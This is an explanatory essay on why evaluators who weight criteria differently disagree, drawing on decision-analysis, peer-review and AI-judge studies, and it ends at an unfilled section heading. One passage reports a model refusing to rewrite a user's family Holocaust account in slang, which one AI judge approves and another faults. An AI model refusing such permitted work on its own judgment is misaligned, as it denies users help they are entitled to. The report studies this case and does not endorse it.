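If each of two items is better than the other on some criterion, two evaluators can always weight the criteria so that they disagree. Suppose one evaluator puts a weight of 1 on a criterion where the first item leads and a tiny positive weight on every other criterion. If those other weights are small enough, the first item's losses elsewhere cannot cancel its lead. Doing the same with a criterion where the second item leads reverses the verdict. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) describes this geometrically. Each pair of items divides the space of possible weights in two, along a boundary at right angles to d, the vector of differences between the items' scores. When one item dominates, all the positive weights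 lie on the same side of the boundary.

Whether two evaluators disagree depends on how much of one criterion each would give up for another. An evaluator who weights accuracy at 0.7 and clarity at 0.3 would give up as much as 2.33 points of clarity for a point of accuracy, while one who weights them at 0.4 and 0.6 would give up only 0.67. They disagree whenever the more accurate response loses between 0.67 and 2.33 points of clarity for each point of accuracy it gains, as A does with a loss of 1.33. If A lost 3 points, both would choose the clearer response, and if it lost half a point, both would choose the more accurate one.

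Evaluators who rank the criteria in the same order agree on more pairs than dominance guarantees, even if their exact weights differ. To compare two items, subtract the second item's score from the first's on each criterion, then add up the differences from the heaviest criterion to the lightest. If the running total never falls below zero, the first item has *cumulative dominance* and wins or ties under any weights in that order. For example, a response that leads by 4 on accuracy and trails by 3 on clarity has running totals of 4 and 1, so it wins for anyone who gives accuracy at least as much weight as clarity. Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* found that both cumulative and ordinary dominance were common in 51 real datasets.

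Researchers have also checked which comparisons between countries hold when the weights change. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank robustness of composite indices*, found that some comparisons in the Human Development Index hold under any weights while others are fragile. Seth and McGillivray (2016), in *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, looked at countries whose index rose between 1980 and 2013 and found that more than two thirds of the improvements did not hold under the alternative weights they considered. Foster, McGillivray and Seth show in *Composite Indices* that the number of comparisons that hold depends on how closely the components move together. With two components, for example, a comparison holds under every positive weighting if one country scores higher on both.

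### How often two evaluators disagree

We can draw d as an arrow, with the difference in accuracy running across and the difference in clarity running up. Each pair of weights is also an arrow. The one for (0.7, 0.3) points 23° above the horizontal and the one for (0.4, 0.6) points 56° above it, so the angle between them is 33°.

An evaluator prefers the first item when d points within 90° of their weight arrow, so the boundary between preferring one item and preferring the other is a line at right angles to that arrow. The two evaluators' weight arrows are 33° apart, so their boundaries also cross at 33°. They disagree when d falls in either of the two 33° wedges between the boundaries, which happens in 66/360 of cases, or 18%, if all directions of d are equally likely.

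In general, if u and v are the two evaluators' weights and θ is the angle between them, then

disagreement rate = θ / 180°, where cos θ = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The formula also works for more than two criteria, because only the part of d in the plane of the two weight arrows affects either verdict. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) prove the formula in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, a study of how to combine people's views on what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident.

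Directions are rarely all equally likely, since some criteria vary more than others and some rise and fall together. Suppose instead that the differences follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and let S be their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each criterion's differences and the covariance of each pair. Each evaluator's lead w·d is then also normal, and the correlation between the two evaluators' leads is

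r = uᵀSv / √(uᵀSu · vᵀSv)

Here r replaces the cosine, so the disagreement rate is the angle whose cosine is r, divided by 180°. This is Sheppard's formula from 1899, which the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove with a similar angle argument. If S has equal variances and no covariances, r is the ordinary cosine.

With two criteria of equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the example weights give

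r = (0.46 + 0.54ρ) / √((0.58 + 0.42ρ)(0.52 + 0.48ρ))

If an evaluator compares randomly chosen pairs, ρ is the correlation between accuracy and clarity scores across the pool. The same formula gives the share of pairs with a trade-off, since an evaluator who cared only about accuracy and one who cared only about clarity would disagree on exactly these pairs.

| Correlation between accuracy and clarity | Pairs with a trade-off | Disagreement on all pairs | Disagreement on pairs with a trade-off |
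|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 6% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 11% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 18% | 37% |
| −0.5 | 67% | 30% | 45% |
| −0.8 | 80% | 45% | 57% |
| −0.95 | 90% | 66% | 74% |

The correlation between accuracy and clarity matters mainly because it changes how many pairs involve a trade-off, but it also changes the terms of the trade-offs. When the correlation is strongly negative, one item in most pairs is better on clarity by roughly as much as it is worse on accuracy, and these two evaluators disagree about which item is better in such pairs. At a correlation of −1, they would disagree about every pair.

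But a negative correlation does not always make evaluators disagree more often. An evaluator with weights of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on clarity disagrees with the one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on 9.4% of pairs when the criteria are uncorrelated, 9.5% when the correlation is −0.8, and 5.8% when it is −0.95. Both would give up a point of clarity for a point of accuracy, so they agree about the typical trade-off.

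Unequal spreads can also make different weights less likely to lead to different verdicts. If accuracy scores vary three times as much as clarity scores and the two are uncorrelated, the evaluators in the example disagree on 10% of pairs instead of 18%.

### Mixed pools and shortlists

In a pool that mixes good and bad work, scores on different criteria are usually positively correlated, because careful writers tend to be both more accurate and clearer than careless ones. Suppose each score is the sum of the item's general quality, with a standard deviation of 2, and a part specific to the criterion, with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the criteria is then 4/5, and the two evaluators disagree on 6% of pairs. If they keep the same weights but compare only items of the same general quality, the correlation falls to 0 and they disagree on 18%.

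Shortlisting can push the correlation between criteria below zero. Once someone has removed every dominated item, any remaining item that is better in one respect is worse in another. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, estimated the correlations by simulating items along curves on which a gain on one criterion always means a loss on the other. The correlations ranged from −0.73, where the losses were mild, to −1, where every gain brought an equal loss. These curves are idealized, but a real shortlist of eight cars had a correlation of −0.87 between quality and low cost.

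Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, give an example with eight imaginary cars that have random scores on four criteria. In the full set, all the criteria correlate positively with each other. Four of the cars are dominated, and among the other four, the second criterion has correlations of −0.89 and −0.62 with the third and fourth. These are the two best cars:

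| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 2 | 37 | 77 | 99 | 96 | 65.10 | 77.25 |
| Car 3 | 89 | 85 | 28 | 63 | 78.70 | 66.25 |

The two sets of totals correlate at 0.90 across the four cars, but a different car comes first in each. A buyer who holds the unequal weights but chooses with an equal-weight formula would lose 17% of the available value, as measured by the buyer's own weights.

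Stillwell and Edwards also report a larger simulation by David Seaver, with 1,000 items and five criteria. Totals with weights in the ratio 81:49:25:9:1 had a correlation of 0.75 with equal-weight totals in the whole set, and of 0.51 among the 100 items that no other item dominated. If the totals were normally distributed, the two sets of weights would rank 23% of pairs differently in the whole set and 33% among the 100 items. Weights in the ratio 9:7:5:3:1, which put the criteria in the same order, gave correlations of 0.97 and 0.96 with the original totals. Evaluators who agree on the order of the criteria may therefore agree on most verdicts even when their weights are very different.

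### Why equal weights often predict well

In the 1970s, several psychologists who studied how to predict an outcome from several scores, such as a student's grades, argued that the choice of weights hardly matters. Regression finds the weights that best fit past data. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) set out to prove that replacing these with equal weights makes predictions only slightly less accurate.

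Wainer's theorem assumes k uncorrelated predictors on a common scale, with the best weight for each equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. He states that using 0.5 for all of them loses, on average, less than k/96 of the variance in the outcome. The correct figure is k/48, because the average squared distance of the best weights from 0.5 is 1/48. With three predictors, the loss is therefore about 6% of the variance rather than 3%, which is still modest. Stillwell and Edwards acknowledge that Wainer made errors in estimating the loss but accept his conclusion for many prediction problems.

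Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) brought together evidence from real predictions. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes. For the random weights, Dawes and a colleague drew 10,000 sets, constraining only the signs, and averaged the results. The regression weights were estimated from one part of the data and used to predict outcomes in another.

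| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and beat regression in both student examples. Dawes explains this by a *flat maximum*, meaning predictions get only slightly worse as the weights move away from the best ones. Regression also has to estimate its weights, and in a small sample it fits some of the noise. According to *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026), it does worse than equal weights when its estimation errors are larger than the true differences in importance. Dawes recommends at least 15 to 20 observations per predictor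 for regression. The first-year grades came from 90 students with 10 predictors each, while the psychiatric study, where regression did better, had 861 patients and 11 predictors. A later compromise, described in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019), estimates the weights but pulls them towards equality.

Wainer's advice applies only when high scores on every predictor point in the same direction and the predictors correlate positively with one another. Dawes adds that the predictors must first be on a common scale. If a rubric includes clarity twice under different names, equal weights count it twice. Equal weights give the most precise average when every pair of components has the same correlation, according to *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026), but weights based on the actual covariances can do better when some components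 nearly duplicate others.

Positive correlations between criteria bring differently weighted totals closer together, and this effect grows with the number of criteria. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, compared equal weights with rank weights, which run from 10 down to 1 for ten criteria. His formula gives a correlation of 0.89 between the two totals if the ten criteria are uncorrelated, and 0.99 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, averages each criterion's correlations with all the criteria, including its correlation of 1 with itself. If these averages are all positive, the correlation between an equal-weight total and any other total with positive weights is at least the lowest average. For two criteria with a correlation of 0.8, the totals therefore have a correlation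 of at least 0.9.

### Where equal weights fail

Evaluators whose totals are highly correlated can still reach opposite verdicts on many pairs. Dawes notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale. By Sheppard's formula, evaluators who used these two sums would disagree on 20% of randomly chosen pairs. Newman's correlations of 0.89 and 0.99 correspond to disagreement on 15% and 5% of pairs. A change in weights that only slightly worsens the prediction of grades across a whole class can therefore reverse many comparisons.

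The evidence also comes from predictions that researchers could check against an outcome. If two evaluators value accuracy and clarity differently, there may be no outcome that shows whose weights predict better. The 1970s results can still indicate how often the evaluators' verdicts will differ, but only for pools with correlations similar to those studied.

McClelland's main objection was that these results concern whole populations, while decisions usually concern shortlists. If someone's true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal-weight totals correlate at 0.89 with theirs when the criteria are uncorrelated. When the criteria correlate at −0.93, which he considered typical of a moderate trade-off, the correlation between the totals drops to 0.35. Dawes recognized that selection affects how criteria correlate, writing that the predictors tend to correlate negatively among students who have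 already been admitted.

McClelland also measured how much value a decision-maker loses by choosing one item with the wrong weights. Suppose the available items lie on a quarter-circle between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the true weights are again 0.75 and 0.25. The best item is at (0.95, 0.32), with a total of 0.79. A decision-maker who used equal weights would choose (0.71, 0.71), which is worth 0.71 under the true weights, or 90% of the maximum. One who reversed the weights would choose (0.32, 0.95), which is worth only 0.47. For trade-offs this severe, getting the order of the weights right matters more than their exact values. Any estimate of the smaller weight between 0.1 and 0.4 gives at least 95% of the maximum.

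Dawes and McClelland drew different lessons from the same case. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would be better at stopping an attacker, and opponents feared that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had policymakers name the criteria and ballistics experts score 80 bullets. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally. They used the resulting formula to select a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure, and the city adopted it. Dawes took this to show that people mainly need to know which variables to look at and how to add.

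McClelland calculated which bullet would rank first under every possible weighting of stopping power and low injury, with both criteria scaled from 0 to 1.

| Weight on stopping power | Winning bullet's stopping power | Winning bullet's score for low injury |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.33 to 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Above 0.54 | 1 | 0 |

Equal weights select the middle bullet. Someone who gives stopping power a weight of 0.7 would score that bullet at 0.45 and the most powerful one at 0.70. The middle bullet was better than the old one on both criteria, so everyone had reason to accept it as a replacement. But people with different weights still had reason to prefer different bullets.

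### When the combining rule is not a sum

Some other rules become weighted sums after a transformation. For example, an evaluator might raise each criterion score to the power of its weight and multiply the results. Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted sum of the log scores, so the same w·d condition applies to differences between log scores. Feature-based models of RLHF allow for such transformations, since *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* assumes only that preferences are linear in some transformation of an item's attributes. The transformation can still change a verdict. An evaluator with weights of 0.58 and 0.42 prefers A under the ordinary sum but B under the product, because A's low clarity score counts against it more in the product.

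With a gate, the verdict no longer depends only on the differences between the two responses' scores. If the minimum for clarity is 6, A fails. Raising both responses' clarity scores by one point leaves d at (3, −4), but A now passes, and it wins with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Two evaluators with the same weights can also set different minimums, and they then disagree about whether to accept items that score between the two.

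A rule that ranks items only by their lowest criterion score uses no weights, so everyone who applies it to the same scores reaches the same verdict. A's lowest score is 5 and B's is 6, so they all choose B. The rule can also select items that no weighted sum would. Suppose three responses score (9, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 9). The lowest-score rule puts the balanced response first, but under any weights that add up to 1, that response totals 5 and at least one of the others totals 5.5 or more. Similarly, in the Denver data, Dawes counted eight bullets that no other bullet dominated, but only three of them could win under a weighted sum.

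Dominance still prevents opposite verdicts under any rule in which a higher criterion score never lowers the overall score, but the dominant response may now tie instead of winning. For example, if two responses both fail a gate, both score 0, even if one is better on every criterion.

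## How much real disagreement comes from different weights?

Evaluators who weight the criteria differently usually score them differently too. Few studies collect both the criterion scores and the repeated judgments needed to measure how much disagreement comes from the weights. In studies that record criterion scores, evaluators seem to disagree more about the scores than about how to combine them.

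### Disagreement about chatbot answers

Developers of reward models have usually treated disagreement between evaluators as noise and trained on the majority's choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) questioned this practice in *Diverging Preferences*, using a 2024 taxonomy of disagreements. They examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of chatbot responses. They called a pair divergent if people preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In one dataset, 39% of the pairs were divergent, and in the other, 24% were.

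The researchers identified ten causes of disagreement, and a pair could have several. Length was the most common, playing a part in 38% of the divergent pairs in the first dataset and 44% in the second. Format mattered in 20% and 32%, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in a response in 14% and 24%.

Some of these causes correspond to one of the four sources of disagreement. People who read a prompt differently are judging the responses against different criteria, and someone who misses an error gives a different score for accuracy. Length is harder to classify. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the chatbot answers in either 356 words or 53. A person who prefers the short answer might care more about brevity than completeness. Or they might think the extra 300 words add nothing, and score both answers the same for completeness.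 The taxonomy shows which features of a response divide people, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Seven readers and 60 pairs of stories

The study *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* is a more direct attempt to trace disagreement to weights. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of roughly 500-word stories. For each pair, two AI models from the same company each wrote a story from the same premise. Only one model had been trained to reason at length before answering.

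For every pair, the readers chose the better story on five dimensions: authenticity, empathy, engagement, power to provoke emotion, and narrative complexity. They also chose the story they preferred overall. They could not declare a tie, so the study collected 2,520 choices.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. The main reported figure, 0.070, is an average over all six questions.

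| Question | Krippendorff's alpha | How often two readers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.037 | 52.5% |
| Provoking emotion | 0.082 | 54.1% |
| Empathy | 0.186 | 59.2% |
| Engagement | 0.061 | 53.3% |
| Narrative complexity | 0.018 | 52.1% |
| Overall preference | 0.038 | 51.9% |

The researchers estimated each reader's weights by fitting a separate logistic regression that predicted the reader's overall choices from their choices on the five dimensions. Readers 1 and 3 relied relatively heavily on engagement and authenticity, while Readers 4 and 7 gave fairly high weights to several dimensions. For six of the seven readers, the choices on at least one dimension matched the overall choices well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. Kappa, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The researchers concluded that the disagreement probably came from readers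 weighting the dimensions differently rather than from random error.

Different weights don't seem to be the main reason the readers disagreed. They agreed on 54% of dimension choices on average and on 52% of overall choices. If they had differed mainly in their weights, they should have agreed much more often on the dimensions.

The readers agreed so little on the individual dimensions that they would often disagree overall even with identical weights. Suppose every reader prefers the story that wins on at least three dimensions, and that a reader's choices on different dimensions are independent. Two readers who agree on each dimension as often as these did would then agree overall on about 53% of pairs. The low overall agreement is therefore not by itself evidence of different weights. The calculation doesn't rule them out either, because agreement under identical weights could be higher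 if the readers had noticed the same general quality in a story across several dimensions.

The study lists every reader's choices for one pair, in which the stories came from GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

| Reader | Authenticity | Emotion | Empathy | Engagement | Complexity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| 2 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
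| 3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| 5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| 6 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| 7 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |

Each reader preferred the story that won on most of their own dimensions. Equal weights therefore predict all seven overall choices, and disagreement about the dimensions can fully explain the 5–2 split. This is only one of 60 pairs, and the researchers picked it to show a contrast between the readers and an AI judge.

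Different weights alone can't explain that contrast either. The AI judge scored GPT-5's story higher on every dimension, so no positive weights could have reversed its preference. The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the readers gave the reasoning models 55% of their votes.

The regressions are also imprecise. Each uses 60 choices to estimate weights for five dimensions, which gives 12 observations per predictor, fewer than the 15 to 20 that Dawes recommends. A weight in a logistic regression corresponds to the factor by which a reader's odds of preferring a story overall go up when they prefer it on that dimension. With samples this small, two readers' factors would have to differ at least fourfold before chance became an unlikely explanation. The estimates are even less precise if two dimensions usually favour the same story, as empathy and the power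 to provoke emotion might. The researchers describe the groups of similar readers as exploratory.

Another problem is that the readers answered all six questions about a pair together. A reader who already had a favourite may have marked it as more engaging and more authentic for that reason. This would make the overall choices look consistent with the dimension choices, whatever weights the reader used.

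The study can't measure how consistent the readers were over time, because nobody judged the same pair twice. All seven readers agreed on the overall preference for three pairs, but seven people flipping coins would agree on about one pair in 60. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people often form preferences on the spot from whatever considerations stand out, so a reader might weight the dimensions differently from one pair to the next.

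The readers' comments don't always suggest that different weights caused a disagreement. For one pair, Reader 1 called a story "very nonsensical" and Reader 7 called the same story "very cute". They seem to have had different impressions of the story. For another pair, Reader 5 wrote that story A was predictable and that story B felt more authentic, but chose A. That reader may have cared more about something else or clicked the wrong button.

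The stories were closely matched, which probably also contributed to the low agreement. An earlier study used the same five dimensions on a more varied set of stories, including some by people and some by weaker models. The average ratings of five readers had a reliability of 0.60 there, compared with about 0.27 here. When two stories are almost equally good, a small difference in scores or weights can reverse the choice. A stronger test would check whether separate weights predict each person's new choices better than shared weights do. Researchers have tried this on chat data.

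### How peer reviewers get from scores to recommendations

Peer review offers much larger datasets, because many conferences ask reviewers to score a paper on several criteria and then make an overall recommendation. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) quotes the philosopher Carole Lee, who wrote that reviewers can weight the criteria differently even when given the same instructions. Researchers call this problem *commensuration bias*.

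Gouk and Shah, in *Mitigating Subjectivity in Peer Review via Artificial Intelligence*, looked for disagreement caused by different weights at AAAI 2022, a major AI conference where reviewers scored papers on eight criteria. They called two reviews *strongly inconsistent* if one had criterion scores that dominated the other's but a lower overall recommendation. Two reviews with the same criterion scores but different recommendations were also inconsistent. The reviews can be of different papers, so this comparison leaves out disagreement about how well a paper does on each criterion.

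When reviewers use different weights, a paper can get a lower total than another even if it scores at least as well on every criterion. Suppose one reviewer weights accuracy at 0.7 and clarity at 0.3, and gives a paper 9 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, for a total of 7.5. Another reviewer weights accuracy at 0.4 and clarity at 0.6, and gives a second paper 9 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, for a total of only 6.6.

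Gouk and Shah report many inconsistencies. They also used the AAAI reviews to learn a common rule for turning criterion scores into recommendations, and compared each reviewer's recommendation with the rule's. In 177 reviews, the two differed by at least 2 points on a 10-point scale, and the largest gap was 7. AAAI receives thousands of papers, so these 177 reviews were probably a small share of the total.

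Weights are only one possible reason for a gap. A reviewer might be generally harsher than others, might consider something outside the eight criteria, or might apply the same weights inconsistently. Gouk and Shah's method separates these four reasons from disagreement about the criterion scores, but it can't separate them from each other. A gap of 7 points is more likely to come from a serious flaw outside the criteria, or from a mistake, than from unusual weights. For instance, if a reviewer gave every criterion nearly the same score, any weighted average would be close to that score.

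Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, estimated how much such gaps affect decisions. They used reviews from ICLR 2026, another AI conference, where reviewers scored each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation. From these reviews, they learned a common rule for turning criterion scores into an overall rating, requiring only that a higher criterion score never lower the rating. The contribution score was by far the best predictor of the rating. They then replaced each reviewer's rating with the one the rule gave for that reviewer's criterion scores. Under a simplified model of how the conference makes decisions, this would change nearly 16% of them.

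They take this as a sign that differences in reviewers' preferences significantly affect decisions. But their calculation removes the effects of general harshness and inconsistency along with those of different weights, and it leaves out any merit or flaw outside the three criteria. Standardizing the weights alone would probably change fewer decisions.

Reviewers can also combine scores in ways that no set of fixed weights captures. Kitch and Shah cite a study of kidney allocation in which half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. If an analyst fits a weighted sum to such a person's judgments, the estimated weights depend partly on which cases the person saw.

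Kitch and Shah also compared AI models that had written scientific reviews. GPT-4o's way of combining criterion scores was closer to human reviewers' than Llama 3.1 70B's was, and it was more consistent from one review to the next. AI judges can therefore differ from people both in how they combine scores and in how consistently they do it.

These differences also appear when people judge peer reviews. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), people at the NeurIPS 2022 conference rated the quality of paper reviews. They disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers, and varied about as much in how they turned criterion scores into an overall score.

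### A rough upper limit from grant reviews

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has reviewers score grant applications on five criteria (significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment) and then give an overall impact score. All the scores run from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The NIH lets reviewers weight the criteria as they see fit, so some reviewers might weight them differently for different applicants.

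In *NIH peer review*, Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020) tested whether reviewers weighted the criteria differently for Black and white applicants. In the 2014–2016 funding rounds they studied, 10.2% of applications from Black scientists won funding, compared with 18.5% of those from white scientists. They matched applications by field, career stage and other characteristics, and analysed 7,471 reviews of 2,566 applications. They then estimated how much one point on each criterion added to the overall score, and whether that amount depended on the applicant's race.

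| Criterion | Weight for white applicants | Difference for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.598 | +0.041 |
| Significance | 0.258 | −0.034 |
| Innovation | 0.129 | −0.020 |
| Investigators | 0.057 | +0.018 |
| Environment | 0.022 | −0.010 |

Only the difference for approach met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. A higher score is worse, so the extra weight penalizes Black applicants more heavily for weaknesses in their approach. But the differences partly cancel out. If an application scores 4 on every criterion, the estimates imply an overall score 0.04 points better for a Black applicant than for a white one. Differences in weighting rarely changed the expected overall score by as much as 0.1 points.

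Black applicants' overall scores were 0.47 points worse than those of matched white applicants. After controlling for criterion scores, the gap fell to 0.01 points. Almost all of the gap was therefore already present in the criterion scores before reviewers combined them. The study does not establish why the criterion scores differed.

This result concerns the average weights for two groups of applicants, and individual reviewers could still have weighted the criteria very differently. The study's estimates give a rough upper limit on how much such differences mattered. After adjustment for applicant and application characteristics, the variance in overall scores between reviewers of the same application was about 1.90. It fell to about 0.40 when the model also included the reviewers' criterion scores, with the same weights for every reviewer. Differences in criterion scores therefore account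 for about 79% of the variance between reviewers.

The other 21% includes the effects of different weights, general harshness, inconsistency, considerations outside the five criteria, and rounding, since reviewers can only give whole numbers. So if the reviewers scored the criteria independently of their overall judgment, different weights account for at most about a fifth of the variance.

A reviewer who wants to fund an application might decide on the overall score first and then choose criterion scores to justify it. Reviewers with different priorities would then report different criterion scores, and the model would attribute their disagreement to those scores. Erosheva and colleagues note that their analysis does not assume that reviewers score the criteria first. The analysis also can't show whether two reviewers who scored innovation differently saw different things in the application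 or meant different things by "innovation".

### Reading the same principles differently

Evaluators given the same written criteria may still interpret them differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, using OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. They collected 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models to prompts that forced a choice between two legitimate values. They then gave three AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full Model Spec and asked whether each response complied with it.

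The three judges had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several judges and uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Claude found a problem with 48% of the responses, o3 with 36% and Gemini with 37%, but none of the three was consistently the strictest.

The researchers read the judges' explanations and concluded that most of the disagreements came from interpreting the principles differently. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The judge o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false. Claude objected that leaving out well-established theories violated the principle of factual accuracy. The two judges agreed about what the response contained, but not about whether an omission can make it inaccurate.

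Other cases look more like a difference in weights. A user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang with emojis, and the model refused. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a principle that lets a model push back when a request is against the user's interests. Claude judged that the model should have helped, because users may ask for changes to their own material. The judges may have understood both principles but disagreed about which should take priority. The researchers also describe this case as balancing the user's autonomy against ethical responsibility.

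The judges gave each response a single verdict rather than a score on each principle, so the study can't measure how many disagreements were of each kind. Its prompts were also designed to create conflicts between values, which probably made both kinds more common than they would be in ordinary conversations.

Asking about each criterion separately makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, studied how people classify sentences in commercial documents by the kind of benefit they promise, such as lower costs or greater safety. Experts had divided the three kinds of benefit into nine yes-or-no questions. A few of the questions produced most of the disagreement. Nearly half of the sentences that promised a benefit promised more than one kind. Two people could agree on all nine answers for such a sentence and still put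 it in different categories, because they disagreed about which benefit mattered most. Clearer definitions would help with the ambiguous questions but would not resolve that disagreement.

### Disagreement that remains when the weights are fixed

If a rubric sets the weight of each criterion and software adds up the points, any disagreement about the total must come from the criterion scores. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used this setup to grade three AI systems that write research reports, with 931 pass-or-fail criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both judged every system on every criterion.

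The two judges gave the same answer 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. A judge can fairly easily check whether a report names a method, but people and models can reasonably differ about whether its criticism of that method is good enough.

| System graded | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash |
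|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Each score is the share of available points that a system earned. Gemini 3 Flash scored all three systems higher than Claude did, by up to 0.15, even though both judges used identical weights. Both ranked the systems in the same order, so the many disagreements about single criteria had little effect on the ranking. However, the difference between the top two was statistically significant only in Claude's scores.

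*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, August 2026) found much closer agreement. AI models answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Six AI judges graded the answers: two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences in how generous the judges were explained 0.2%. Another 4.3% came from judges reacting differently to particular answers.

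The judges had nothing to weight on most of the questions, so these results don't show that fixed points remove almost all disagreement. Six questions had no published rubric, twelve had a single criterion, and only six had two or more criteria.

Lin also used twelve of the questions to test which part of the rubric mattered. The judges graded the same answers with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither. Lin measured reliability as the share of variance in the scores that came from real differences between the answers.

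| What the judges received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and point levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and their points made no measurable difference to reliability, but removing the official answer as well reduced it sharply. The judges apparently agreed because they knew the correct answer. Without the official answer, they could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question, where they could work out the answer themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer, the spread between the answers' scores fell to about a third of what it had been. The study therefore provides little evidence that fixed points or clear criteria produce agreement. It also included no human graders, so the judges could agree with each other and still differ from an examiner.

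Lin's essay questions are closer to the cases where weights matter, because an essay can be well argued but badly written. The six models' essays received scores within 0.04 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of how much guidance the judges had. Either the essays were equally good or the judges could not tell them apart.

A low reliability figure can also be misleading, as the essays show. The six questions without a published rubric, most of them essays or other free writing, had a reliability of only 0.466, but the judges' scores for the same answer were no further apart than on the questions with detailed rubrics. Reliability was low because scores varied so little from one answer to another. The same could be true of the closely matched short stories, so low agreement there need not mean that the readers had unusually different tastes.

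A rubric with fixed points can also leave out something that evaluators care about. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers assessed AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. The researchers had prompted a model to produce the work at three levels of quality. In some assessments the lawyers used a rubric with points set by legal experts, and in others they only chose the better of two pieces. Rankings from the pairwise choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for rankings from the rubric scores.

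The rubrics may have weighted their criteria wrongly or omitted qualities that the lawyers noticed when comparing whole documents. The intended order came from the researchers' prompts, so it is only a substitute for a client's or a court's view. Still, the shared rubrics gave all the lawyers the same weights, and in this experiment their scores barely distinguished the better work from the worse.

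## Can each evaluator's weights be learned and kept separate?

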